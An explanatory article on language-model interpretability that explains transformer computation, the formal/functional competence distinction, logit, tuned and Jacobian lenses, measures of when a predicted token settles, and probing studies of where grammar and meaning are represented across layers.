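# Separating fluent form from computed content inside language models

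## What form and content mean, and how a model produces a word

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, over and over, what comes next. Among the things it can write is this:

> The **capital** of **Australia** is **Sydney**.

The sentence is grammatical but false, since the capital is Canberra. English usage almost determines the words in plain type. "Capital" needs an article before it, "of" is the usual link to the country, and a singular subject takes "is" rather than "are". The words in bold express the claim. Grammar limits the last of them to a noun or some kind of description, but "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Toronto" fit equally well.

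A model computes each word in stages, and researchers can inspect these stages to see when the prediction settles. They often find that grammatical words settle early and facts or answers settle later. How far this pattern holds matters for two questions. The first is why models write fluent sentences that are wrong. The sentence may take shape before the fact is available, or a wrong fact may go through the same process as a right one. The second is how far safety evaluations can rely on a model's writing. Developers and outside bodies use these tests to judge whether a model is dangerous, and they rely heavily on text the model writes. A well-written answer might describe reasoning the model didn't do.

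### From text to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in full in *Speech and Language Processing*. Finding where in a model a word is formed requires only part of their account.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also records the token's position. In the original transformer of 2017, each vector had 512 numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vectors, one layer after another. A model may have 12 layers, or 96, or more.

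Each layer has two working parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For a position i, the model scores how closely each position j up to i matches it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the vectors in those proportions:

output at i = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, over all j ≤ i

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight and vⱼ is a transformed copy of the vector at position j. A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, and each one is called an attention head. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where attention at "it" puts heavy weight on "chicken" and "road" because the pronoun could refer to either. Attention also lets a model write "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer noun "cabinet".

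The other part, the feed-forward network, is a small neural network that works on one position at a time. It applies the same weights at every position, though the weights differ from layer to layer.

Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to what is already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer turns an incoming vector x into x″ like this:

x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors before it)

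x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it.

After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix that turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores s into probabilities:

P(token w) = exp(s_w) / Σ exp(s_v), over all tokens v in the vocabulary

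In Stanford course slides (2025), a model given the opening "So long and thanks for all" assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including "aardvark" and "abaft". The program then picks one token, in this case "the", appends it to the text and runs the whole model again.

The model predicts "Sydney" from the vector at "is", the token before it, so attention has to bring information from "capital" and "Australia" to that position before any answer can appear there. A standard transformer uses as many layers to predict "of" as to predict "Sydney", and the remaining layers still run even if "of" is already the leading prediction halfway up. Because the vector has the same number of entries at every layer, researchers can try to translate it into words at a middle layer, using methods called lenses.

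The procedure assigns a probability to "of" and "Sydney" as tokens, without labeling the first as grammar and the second as fact. Those labels come from linguistics and psychology, which offer more than one way to distinguish the two.

### Function words and content words

Function words mainly serve a grammatical purpose. They include articles, prepositions, conjunctions, pronouns and auxiliary verbs, and a language has a small stock of them that hardly grows. Content words are nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and languages add new ones all the time. In the sentence about Sydney, all the function words are in plain type and all the content words are in bold.

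Function words such as "not" and "without" can determine what a sentence means. "Take this drug with alcohol" and "take this drug without alcohol" differ only in the preposition, which reverses the instruction. A content word, meanwhile, can be almost certain from its context, as "Emirates" is after "the United Arab". A word's class and its predictability are therefore different properties, though they tend to go together because function words are frequent and most are easy to guess. Predictability can also vary within a single content word. When a model splits a rare name into tokens, the first may be hard to predict and the second almost certain.

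### Formal and functional competence

In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) distinguish two abilities. Formal linguistic competence is getting the language itself right, and functional linguistic competence is using language to get things done in the world.

Formal competence covers which strings could be words ("blick" could be an English one, "bnick" could not), how words take endings, which words fit which slots, and how words combine into sentences. It includes oddities. English speakers reject "a days" but accept "a beautiful five days in New York". Functional competence draws on abilities that are not specific to language, and Mahowald and colleagues sort these into four domains:

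- formal reasoning, such as logic and arithmetic
- world knowledge, both facts and common sense
- situation modelling, which means keeping track of the people, things and events in a story or conversation
- social reasoning, such as working out what a speaker believes or intends

Both sentences in "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." are grammatical, but together they show a failure of situation modelling. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" shows a failure of world knowledge.

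Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and how those meanings combine, as formal competence. They count general knowledge about the things words refer to, such as the fact that pumpkins are usually orange, as functional competence.

They drew the distinction to prevent two mistaken inferences, that anything good at language must be good at thinking, and that anything bad at thinking must be a poor model of language. They also judged that models had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. The definitions don't depend on that judgment, which describes models of GPT-4's generation and is now out of date. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, already noted that intensive later training had markedly improved reasoning.

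Research on the brain motivated the distinction. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but responds little when they do arithmetic, follow logic or read computer code. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. In the newest study of this kind, *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) asked people to find the rule that turns one list of numbers into another. The language network barely responded to this task, and its response to sentences was more than four times as strong. Two patients with severe aphasia, who scored at or near chance on grammar tests, also looked for such rules. One found 19 of 25 and the other 39 of 40, both within the normal range.

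Not everyone accepts the argument. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, call the method circular because it picks out areas by their response to language and then tests whether those same areas are selective for language. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, deny that separate brain areas make thought independent of language. They also reject the formal/functional distinction for language models. They grant that a model probably uses quite different mechanisms for verb agreement and for medical diagnosis, but deny it follows that the ability to diagnose owes nothing to language.

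A brain scan cannot settle how a transformer works. Mahowald and colleagues only conjectured that models which master both competences might need separate mechanisms for them. Hanna and colleagues have since tested this by comparing circuits, the small parts of a model that suffice for a given task.

### Four contrasts that are easy to run together

The phrase "form against content" covers at least four distinctions. Each draws the line between form and content in a different place, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

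**Function words against content words** is a contrast between classes of word, and a researcher can apply it to any text using a list of function words. Suppose a lens shows the model predicting "of" ten layers earlier than it predicts "Sydney". This result is about these words and does not yet show that the model handles grammar before meaning, because "of" is also more common and easier to guess.

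The contrast between **grammar and meaning** can occur within a single word. "Keys" has a stem that carries meaning and an ending that marks the plural. Grammar alone decides between "sleep" and "sleeps", which are two forms of the same content word. Mahowald and colleagues describe tests that give a model deliberate nonsense, such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair", and check whether it continues with "sleep" or "sleeps". Models do this well in several languages, with no sensible meaning to help them. This contrast is different from the one between formal and functional competence, because formal competence includes word meaning as well as grammar. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reports that the same language areas in the human brain process both. Separating grammar from word meaning inside a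 model would therefore distinguish two parts of language, but would not yet show anything about reasoning.

**Wording against concept** is the difference between an idea and the ways of expressing it. "Five" and "5" are different tokens for one number. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, gave five models sums in both notations, such as "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", and found similar circuits. When they asked the models to spell out the same expressions instead of calculating them, they found different circuits. In these experiments, the circuits depended more on the task than on the notation. Something similar seems to hold across languages. The Decoder reports that earlier research at Anthropic found concepts inside its model Claude that do not depend on any particular language. But a concept can be independent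 of wording and still be wrong. A model that has settled on Sydney in some language-neutral form will give the wrong answer in French as well.

The contrast between **fluent speech and multi-step reasoning** matters most for safety evaluations. In people, either ability can be impaired while the other is largely intact. The aphasia patients reason without fluent speech. Fedorenko and colleagues point to the reverse in Down syndrome and Williams syndrome, which involve varying degrees of intellectual disability but leave language close to typical, and in some people with brain damage who speak normally but struggle to solve problems.

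Models also show a gap between form and content in the order of learning. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) followed a model through its training and scored the text it generated for linguistic acceptability. The model began producing well-formed prose fairly abruptly, between 5 and 13 billion tokens of training text. Tests of school mathematics, world knowledge and common sense showed no matching transition. This is good evidence that a model can become fluent without a corresponding jump in these other abilities. It is weaker evidence that the abilities are separate in the finished model, because abilities acquired at different times might still use the same parts.

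Recall also differs from multi-step reasoning, although both belong to functional competence. To complete "The capital of Australia is", a model needs one fact. Completing "The capital of the country whose largest city is Sydney is" by reasoning takes two steps, from Sydney to Australia and from Australia to Canberra. The grammar of the last word is the same in both. A correct answer to the second prompt doesn't show that the model took both steps, because Sydney and Canberra often appear together in text and the model could produce "Canberra" by association, without using Australia.

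## Reading a prediction layer by layer

To check whether a model used "Australia" as an intermediate step in predicting "Canberra", a researcher can look at the vector at the last "is" partway through the layers. A lens turns that vector into a ranked list of tokens, using a substitute for the layers that haven't run yet. The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses use different substitutes, so they can give different lists for the same vector.

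### The logit lens

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist took vectors from the middle of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and put them straight through the unembedding as if they had come from the last layer:

logit lens at layer k = softmax(U · norm(xₖ))

Here xₖ is the residual stream after layer k, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its final step, and U is the unembedding. Logits are the scores before softmax. The final vector equals xₖ plus what the later layers add, and the logit lens sets those additions to zero.

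On GPT-2, the results made sense. Partway through the model, the leading guess after "model with 175" was "million". After "an aut", the start of "an autoregressive", the leading guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with "oregressive". By the middle layers, the final token was usually near the top of the list, if not yet first.

The lens is not guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist pointed out, one could build a model that does the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer. It would write the same text, but the lens would return nonsense. The lens probably works on GPT-2 because each layer only adds to the vector and because training penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones.

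The lens works less well on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, two openly available models, the top token was often just the last token the model had read. They also measured the lens's bias by averaging the probability it gives each token over a large sample of text and comparing this with the average in the model's real output. The gap, measured as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By comparison, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits, although one model was 75 times the size of the other.

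Bias of this size can distort any estimate of when an answer emerges. If the lens gives "Canberra" too little probability at every middle layer, "Canberra" will seem to arrive late even if the model computed it early.

Early readouts can also be almost blank. In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 1,000 trivia questions and unembedded its vectors at an early layer. Entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability, averaged 11.75 there and 1.37 at the output. An even spread over the model's roughly 128,000 tokens would give 11.76. On average, fewer than one of the top 25 tokens at the early layer was in the top 25 at the output. Yu and colleagues then had the model skip eight of the later layers. Entropy fell to 2.27, and 15.5 of the 25 tokens matched. The remaining layers worked only from the early vectors, so a blank readout is weak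 evidence that those vectors contain nothing useful.

The logit lens can also miss a token that the model has already read. In one of nostalgebraist's tests, GPT-2 read a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". It predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word reached the top of the readout only in the last few layers. In the earlier layers, the model must have kept some record of the word in a form that the logit lens could not turn into a prediction.

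### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues traced part of the trouble to the zeros. If the later layers add something far from zero on average, leaving it out gives the unembedding a kind of vector it never normally receives. They therefore add a constant, bₖ. The coordinates also drift from layer to layer, and a few entries with very large variation appear at some layers and not at others. A matrix, Aₖ, corrects for this:

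tuned lens at layer k = softmax(U · norm(Aₖxₖ + bₖ))

Mathematicians call a map of this form affine. Each layer has its own Aₖ and bₖ. Training leaves the model alone and adjusts only these numbers, to minimize the KL divergence between the model's output and the lens readout:

KL = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / qₖ(w)], over all tokens w

Here p(w) is the probability of token w in the model's real output, and qₖ(w) is its probability under the lens at layer k. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better.

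The correct next word does not appear in the formula, so training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the lens cannot learn anything beyond what the model has already computed. That claim is safer for the whole model than for a single layer. Suppose the vector at layer 15 encodes "Australia" and a request for a capital, and the model's output is "Canberra". Training rewards a matrix that turns this combination directly into "Canberra". The lens would then return the answer at a layer where the model had not yet computed it. An affine map is too simple to do this for every fact, but the readout does not show when it has happened.

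The tuned lens therefore shows how well one could predict the output from a given layer, but it is a poorer guide to what the model has worked out by then. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that answers became readable at earlier layers with the tuned lens than with the logit lens. The paper also used each lens to choose a layer for steering Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Steering adds a vector to the model's activations to push it toward an answer. The logit lens identified the best or nearly the best layer for four of five kinds of task, while the tuned lens did so only for geography. On arithmetic, the tuned lens was off by two layers, and steering at the layer it indicated had a small effect in the wrong direction.

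Results also depend on how well the lens was trained. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, report that a 2025 revision of the tuned-lens paper describes its own released lenses as severely undertrained. Training with the newer Muon optimizer brings the lenses much closer to the model's output. This affects published results, because many researchers download the released lenses instead of training their own. For Pythia, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* offers some reassurance. It scored how readable answers were at each layer with a Muon-trained lens and with the released one, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 to 0.99. But a uniform shift doesn't change a correlation, so settling depths from the released lenses could still be off by a few layers.

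Another concern is that the tuned lens might learn to favor common tokens, because its training formula weights each token by its probability. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* They found that the lens gave common tokens about the same average probability as the model's final layer did. When they retrained the lens so that "the" counted for a thousandth of its usual weight, "the" was still the second most frequent top guess in the early layers.

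This makes a simple training artifact unlikely, but a harder problem remains. When a vector holds almost no information about the next word, the best guess is a common token, so a well-trained lens will return one. A lens that ignored the vector and always returned "the" would make the prediction seem settled before the first layer whenever the next word was "the".

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers at Anthropic designed the Jacobian lens to find the words a model is disposed to say, whether immediately or later in the text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, begin with a small change to the vector at layer k and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vectors at position t and every position after it. A Jacobian is the table of these rates of change, with one entry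 for the effect of each input number on each output number. They average it over many positions and a thousand prompts:

Jₖ = average of ∂x_L,t′ / ∂xₖ,t, over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens at layer k = softmax(U · norm(Jₖxₖ))

Here x_L,t′ is the final-layer vector at position t′. If Jₖ changed nothing, the formula would reduce to the logit lens.

The formula resembles the tuned lens without its constant, but Jₖ measures how the model's output responds to changes in the vector, while Aₖ is trained to imitate the output using any correlation that helps. A direction in the vector affects this lens's reading only if moving along it tends to change the output, and averaging over prompts removes effects peculiar to one prompt. If a vector encodes "Australia", the lens should return "Australia", because across many texts that pattern makes the model more likely to produce the word.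 It can do this even when the answer to the current prompt is "Canberra".

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. As it wrote out the numbers, the readouts from middle layers included "thoughts", "halfway" and "done", and the last two appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The readouts switched to the next token only in the final few layers. They use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that such words account for.

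The Jacobian lens is a poor way to find the layer at which a model settles on its next token, because by design it mixes that token with others that may appear later or not at all. It covers only single-token concepts, and its readouts from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. Its averaged linear approximation can also be wrong for a given prompt.

*J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), a small independent test by a self-described beginner, compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the token that the model would finally predict. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It also did worse at predicting the following five tokens, which should have been its strength. But the test fitted the Jacobian lens on at most 150 sequences, and changing one setting improved its early rankings by up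 to twenty times. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. Given these limitations, the result provides little evidence about large models.

The same test also shows that rankings can mislead. One altered version of the Jacobian lens seemed to beat the logit lens at seven of the 11 layers, but only nine different tokens ever came first in its rankings across 60 prompts, and all were filler such as commas and spaces.

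### When a token counts as settled

A lens gives one list per layer. To say when a token settled, researchers also need a rule that turns those lists into a number.

Gupta and colleagues use two measures based on rank. For the token that the model finally predicts, the first crossing is the earliest layer at which it ranks first, and the last crossing is the layer from which it stays in first place. If the token leads at layer 5, drops back at layer 8 and regains the lead for good at layer 20, its first crossing is 5 and its last crossing is 20. The first crossing is the looser measure because it counts an early lead that may be due to chance.

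Belrose and colleagues define prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top-ranked token stops changing. That token is the final prediction, so prediction depth is the layer at which the final prediction last rises to rank 1.

Rank ignores how far ahead a token is. A token with a probability of 30 percent and one with 99 percent can both be first. Riccio and Maturo instead follow the surprisal of the word that actually occurs and ask where in the stack it changes. Let sᵢ be the surprisal read after layer i, with s₀ read before the first layer, in a model of L layers. The resolution depth is

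D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|, over layers i = 1 to L, where vᵢ = (i − ½) / L

Here vᵢ is the midpoint of layer i on a scale from 0, the bottom of the stack, to 1, the top. D is the average depth of the changes in surprisal, with larger changes counting for more. D is 0.5 when every layer changes surprisal by the same amount.

Suppose two words in an invented four-layer model match in surprisal at the start and at the end. With natural logarithms, a surprisal of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 0.005 percent, and a surprisal of 2 to about 14 percent.

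| Layer | Midpoint vᵢ | Word A: surprisal | Word A: change | Word B: surprisal | Word B: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | | 10 | | 10 | |
| 1 | 0.125 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The changes add up to 8 for each word, so:

D for word A = (0.125 × 1 + 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 5 + 0.875 × 1) / 8 = 4.5 / 8 ≈ 0.56

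D for word B = (0.125 × 6 + 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.5 + 0.875 × 0.5) / 8 = 1.875 / 8 ≈ 0.23

The model ends up assigning both words the same probability, but most of the change for word A comes in the third layer and most of the change for word B comes in the first.

The measures can disagree about a single word. Suppose a word has surprisals of 10, 2, 2, 6 and 2 at layers 0 to 4, and ranks first whenever its surprisal is 2. Its first crossing is at layer 1 and its last is at layer 4. D is 0.44 because it counts the late rise and fall as well as the early drop. The measures may also apply to different words. If a text contains "Sydney" where the model predicts "Canberra", D is computed for "Sydney" and the rank measures are computed for "Canberra".

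Riccio and Maturo used an average instead of a cutoff because tuned lens readings keep changing up to the last layer. Depending on the model, 60 to 89 percent of words reached 90 percent of their total change only in the last fifth of the layers. The average, D, had a median between 0.38 and 0.50, which leaves more room to tell words apart.

To see whether D tracks anything outside the model, they used ten models to compare it with human reading times for 81,957 words of English. People spent longer on words with a high D, and on the word after, than on equally surprising words with a low D. D improved predictions of reading times only about 2 percent as much as surprisal does, and the improvement varied so much between the eight collections of reading data that its average was not distinguishable from zero. Still, the improvement disappeared when they shuffled the order of the layers, and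 networks with random weights did not produce it. Prediction depth did not improve the predictions.

The choice of lens can reverse a result. Belrose and colleagues expected that examples a model learns late in training would also need more layers in the finished model. On all 11 tasks they report for Pythia 12B, examples that took longer to learn tended to have a greater prediction depth when measured with the tuned lens. On a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

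According to Riccio and Maturo, Lioubashevski and colleagues (2025) found that a model's top tokens settle in order, the leading one first and then the runners-up, and that this happens in untrained networks too. The order by itself is therefore not evidence of an orderly computation. It may be partly a result of arithmetic. In a long list of random scores, the gap between first and second place tends to be wider than the gap between second and third, so small additions are less likely to change the top token than the runners-up.

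The rank measures also use the model's last layer as the reference, but that layer is not always the most accurate. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* tested models such as Llama 3.1 8B on sequences from an artificial random process whose ideal predictions are known exactly. Tuned lens readouts were closest to the ideal in the early-to-middle layers and moved slightly away from it in later layers. In such a case, a token that settles late may have settled on a worse prediction than earlier layers gave.

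### Whether the model uses what a lens shows

A lens is an addition to the model, and the later layers do not receive its readout. They may not use the pattern that the lens turned into a word. To test whether they do, researchers must change the vector and observe the output.

Belrose and colleagues did this for the tuned lens as a whole. They searched for the directions in the vector whose erasure most affected the lens, erasing each direction by replacing its value with the average over many texts. They then erased the same directions inside the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and the model had a correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that mattered to the lens but not to the model. Even directions that barely affected the lens had some effect on the model, so the lens captures only part of what the later layers use. This is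 good evidence that the lens reads relevant information in general, but it cannot show that a particular word was a step toward a particular answer.

Activation patching can test whether a model uses the information that a lens reads from one of its layers. Suppose a lens returns "Australia" midway through a prompt asking for the capital of the country whose largest city is Sydney. A researcher runs the model on a matching prompt about Toronto, copies the vector from one layer of that run, and puts it in the same place in the Sydney run. If the model now answers "Ottawa", the copied vector carried information that decides the answer, which might be the country or already the capital. Gurnee and colleagues use a narrower version to separate these cases. They measure how strongly the vector points along the Jacobian lens directions for two words, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest of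 the vector unchanged. If swapping "Australia" and "Canada" changed the answer to "Ottawa", that would be strong evidence that the model was using the country as a step.

Gupta and colleagues used patching to check a transition that they had located with the tuned lens. They took vectors from runs where the model labeled text "positive" or "negative" and put them into runs where it had to answer a multiple-choice question with A, B, C or D. When they patched an early layer of Pythia-6.9B, the model still answered with a letter. When they patched a layer past a transition in the middle layers, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. This method doesn't use a lens, but it placed the transition at about the same layer as the tuned lens had. The same was true of GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B. On Llama3-8B, the tuned lens placed the transition too late because near misses such as "neutral" and lowercase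 letters took up places among the leading tokens.

Early exit is a different test, in which the researcher stops at a middle layer, takes the readout as the model's answer and compares it with the full model's answer. A match shows that the answer was available by that layer. Gupta and colleagues also ran this test, but they used the tuned lens to get the early answers. Any fault in that lens would therefore affect their match rates too, so the rates are not a separate check on it. Even a perfect match would not show whether the model had reached the answer by that layer or the lens had supplied the last step.

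Removing layers avoids that difficulty, because the model's own unembedding produces the answer. Belrose and colleagues deleted the layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time. Deleting the first layer ruined the model's predictions, but deleting any other made almost no difference. This fits the idea that the model improves its guess gradually. It also means that the model may not need the layer where a token first becomes the top prediction in order to produce that token.

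A model can also use information that a lens cannot read. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which researchers add to a model's activity to make it carry out a task. These vectors can steer the model even when the logit lens cannot decode them. A restricted tuned lens, which could rescale a vector's entries but not mix them, made the relevant tokens slightly less readable on four of six models. A researcher who finds no "Australia" in any readout therefore cannot conclude that the model skipped that step.

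## Where grammar and meaning are found across the layers

A lens shows which words a vector points toward, but the vector also has to hold information about words the model has already read. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model must track that "keys" is plural, and a lens might not show this as any particular word. Researchers look for this kind of information with probes.

### How a probe works

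A probe is a small classifier that takes the vectors from one layer and tries to recover a label that comes from outside the model. The label might be a word's part of speech, its place in the structure of the sentence, some aspect of its meaning, or the person a pronoun refers to. The simplest probes are linear:

probe at layer k = softmax(Wₖxₖ + bₖ)

Here xₖ is the vector after layer k, and the output is one probability for each label, such as noun, verb or determiner (a word like "the" or "this"). A researcher trains Wₖ and bₖ on labeled text without changing the model, tests the probe on new text, and repeats this for every layer. If accuracy jumps between layers 3 and 4, layer 4 has made the label easier to read.

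The formula looks much like the tuned lens, but the tuned lens is trained to match the model's own prediction of the next word. At "is" in "The capital of Australia is", a probe can test whether the vector marks "is" as a verb, while a lens shows whether the same vector favors "Canberra" as the next word. A part-of-speech probe that succeeds at layer 2 therefore shows how the model represents a word in its input, but not at which layer it predicts the next one.

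High accuracy can also come from what the probe learns in training rather than what the layers encode. For example, "the" is always a determiner, so a probe can label it correctly just by recognizing the word. A flexible enough probe can even compute a label that the model never computed. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) took two common precautions. They used only linear probes, and they retrained each probe on shuffled labels and subtracted that score from the original. The remaining accuracy is evidence that the information can be read from the layers, though later layers may not use it.

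### The pipeline claim about BERT

The idea that models handle grammar first and meaning later owes much to research on BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT is an encoder that reads a whole passage at once. Its attention runs in both directions, so the vector for a word can draw on the words after it. It learned by filling in hidden words and, unlike a decoder such as GPT-2, does not write text from left to right.

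Earlier language software often worked as a pipeline. One program tagged parts of speech, the next analyzed sentence structure, and later ones worked out who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) probed BERT for eight such tasks and concluded that its layers follow the same order.

They scored the order in two ways. In one, a probe received a weighted mix of all the layers, and training chose the weights. The average layer number under those weights is the task's center of gravity. In the other, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the improvement Δₖ that came with layer k. The expected layer averages the layer numbers in proportion to these improvements:

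expected layer = Σ k Δₖ / Σ Δₖ, over all layers k

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) found that only the expected layer clearly supported the claim. Across the eight tasks, it correlated with the order of the pipeline at 0.93. The center of gravity correlated at 0.32, which could easily be chance with so few tasks.

The expected layer can also be one where the probe doesn't improve at all. If a probe gains 80 percent of its improvement at layer 1 and 20 percent at layer 21, its expected layer is 5. A probe that improves equally at all 24 layers of the larger BERT model has an expected layer of 12.5, so its task looks as if it is handled in the middle layers. Niu and colleagues argue that the expected layer was misleading in this way for the three most semantic tasks, whose improvements were too spread out to have a location. The unevenness of a task's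 improvements across the layers had a correlation of −0.87 with the pipeline order, almost as strong as the expected layer's. For six of the eight tasks, the largest single improvement came at the first layer.

The same critics re-examined another set of ten BERT probing tasks from 2019, which other researchers had sorted into surface, syntactic and semantic. Probes for surface tasks, such as judging sentence length, performed best in the lower layers. When the critics excluded those tasks, the rank correlation between a task's best layer and its supposed level fell from 0.60 to 0.27. Some of the labels were also doubtful. The "semantic" tasks included identifying verb tense and subject number, and Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that these are arguably grammatical.

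The pipeline could still be right. Its critics conclude that the evidence fits equally well with grammar and meaning being processed side by side in all the layers, with meaning more evenly spread.

### Grammar stays readable in newer models

BERT is also small and old by current standards. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026), titled *Echoes of BERT* in a 2025 version, probed 25 models from BERT to Qwen2.5-7B in six languages. The probes tested for lexical identity (the word itself) and inflection (features such as number and tense). Inflection was readable at every layer, while lexical identity was easy to read in early layers and became harder to read in later ones. In "keys", for example, the plural would probably be readable throughout, but "key" would become harder to detect in later layers.

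Grammatical information remains throughout the layers, so this does not fit a simple shift from grammar to meaning. It also does not show that meaning fades, since a vector can stop identifying which word the text used and still keep what the word contributes. Li and Subramani interpret the change as the model replacing the identity of the word it has read with a compact representation that helps with prediction.

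They also found that some models compress their vectors into few dimensions in the middle layers, where probes stayed accurate but steering had less effect. This limits what probing can establish, because a researcher who can read a feature at some layer may not be able to change the model's behavior through it.

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, compared representations of whole sentences in DeepSeek-V3, an open 671-billion-parameter model. They collected about 2,000 pairs of "syntax twins", which have the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired sentences with paraphrases. Their similarity score is high when sentences that are close together in the model's representations have partners that are also close together,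 and zero when the two arrangements are unrelated.

Syntax twins scored above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. The two tests are not equally hard, so this pattern may not mean that the model represents grammar before meaning. A model can get most of a sequence of parts of speech from the words one at a time, but it has to combine words to match "We must carefully observe the rules" with "The rules must be followed with care". Even a model that represented the meaning of each word from the start might show the same rise in paraphrase scores.

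The same experiment tested whether the two kinds of information can come apart. Averaging the vectors of many sentences with the same grammar cancels most of their meanings and leaves a direction S that stands for the grammar. Averaging a sentence's translations into six languages gives a direction for its meaning. To remove the grammar from a sentence vector X, Acevedo and colleagues subtracted the part of X that lies along S:

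X without S = X − (X · S / |S|²) S

They removed the meaning in the same way, and then ran two tests on what was left. One was a probe for the sequence of parts of speech. The other checked how often a sentence's true paraphrase was among the three most similar candidates. These are the results at the best layer for each test:

| Removed from the vector | Correct sequence of parts of speech | True paraphrase in the top three |
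|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Grammar | 10% | 90% |

Grammar and meaning separate well by these tests, but only partly by the similarity score. Removing the meaning left syntax twins about as similar as before, but removing the grammar made paraphrases noticeably less alike, especially in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing the grammar may also remove information about which noun goes with which verb, which is part of a sentence's meaning. The sentences had at most ten words. The two directions together made up no more than about 40 percent of the vectors' squared length, so much of what DeepSeek-V3 represents about a sentence lies outside both.

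### Meaning has no single depth

*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) varied how many words a meaning depends on. Probes tested whether a single thing had a property, such as whether "An apple" is edible; whether two things joined in a text, such as a church and an organ, were related; and whether an analogy held, as in "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, properties of single things were most readable at layers 2 to 7, relations at layers 8 to 12, and analogies at layers 10 to 15.

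The meaning of a single noun was readable very early. A few grammar tests, which Bogdan mentions in a footnote and calls inconclusive, peaked at about the same depth. Probes distinguished past, present and future best at layers 3 to 5, and detected errors such as "I are" best at layers 3 and 4. But accuracy in distinguishing the simple tense from the perfect kept rising until layer 14 and then levelled off. If anything, these results are evidence against the idea that the model finishes the grammar before it starts on the meaning.

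The layer where information peaks also depends on how far the model has to carry it. When Bogdan put about 100 words of filler after the short text and probed the last word of the filler, the same information peaked in deeper layers, although it was no more abstract than before.

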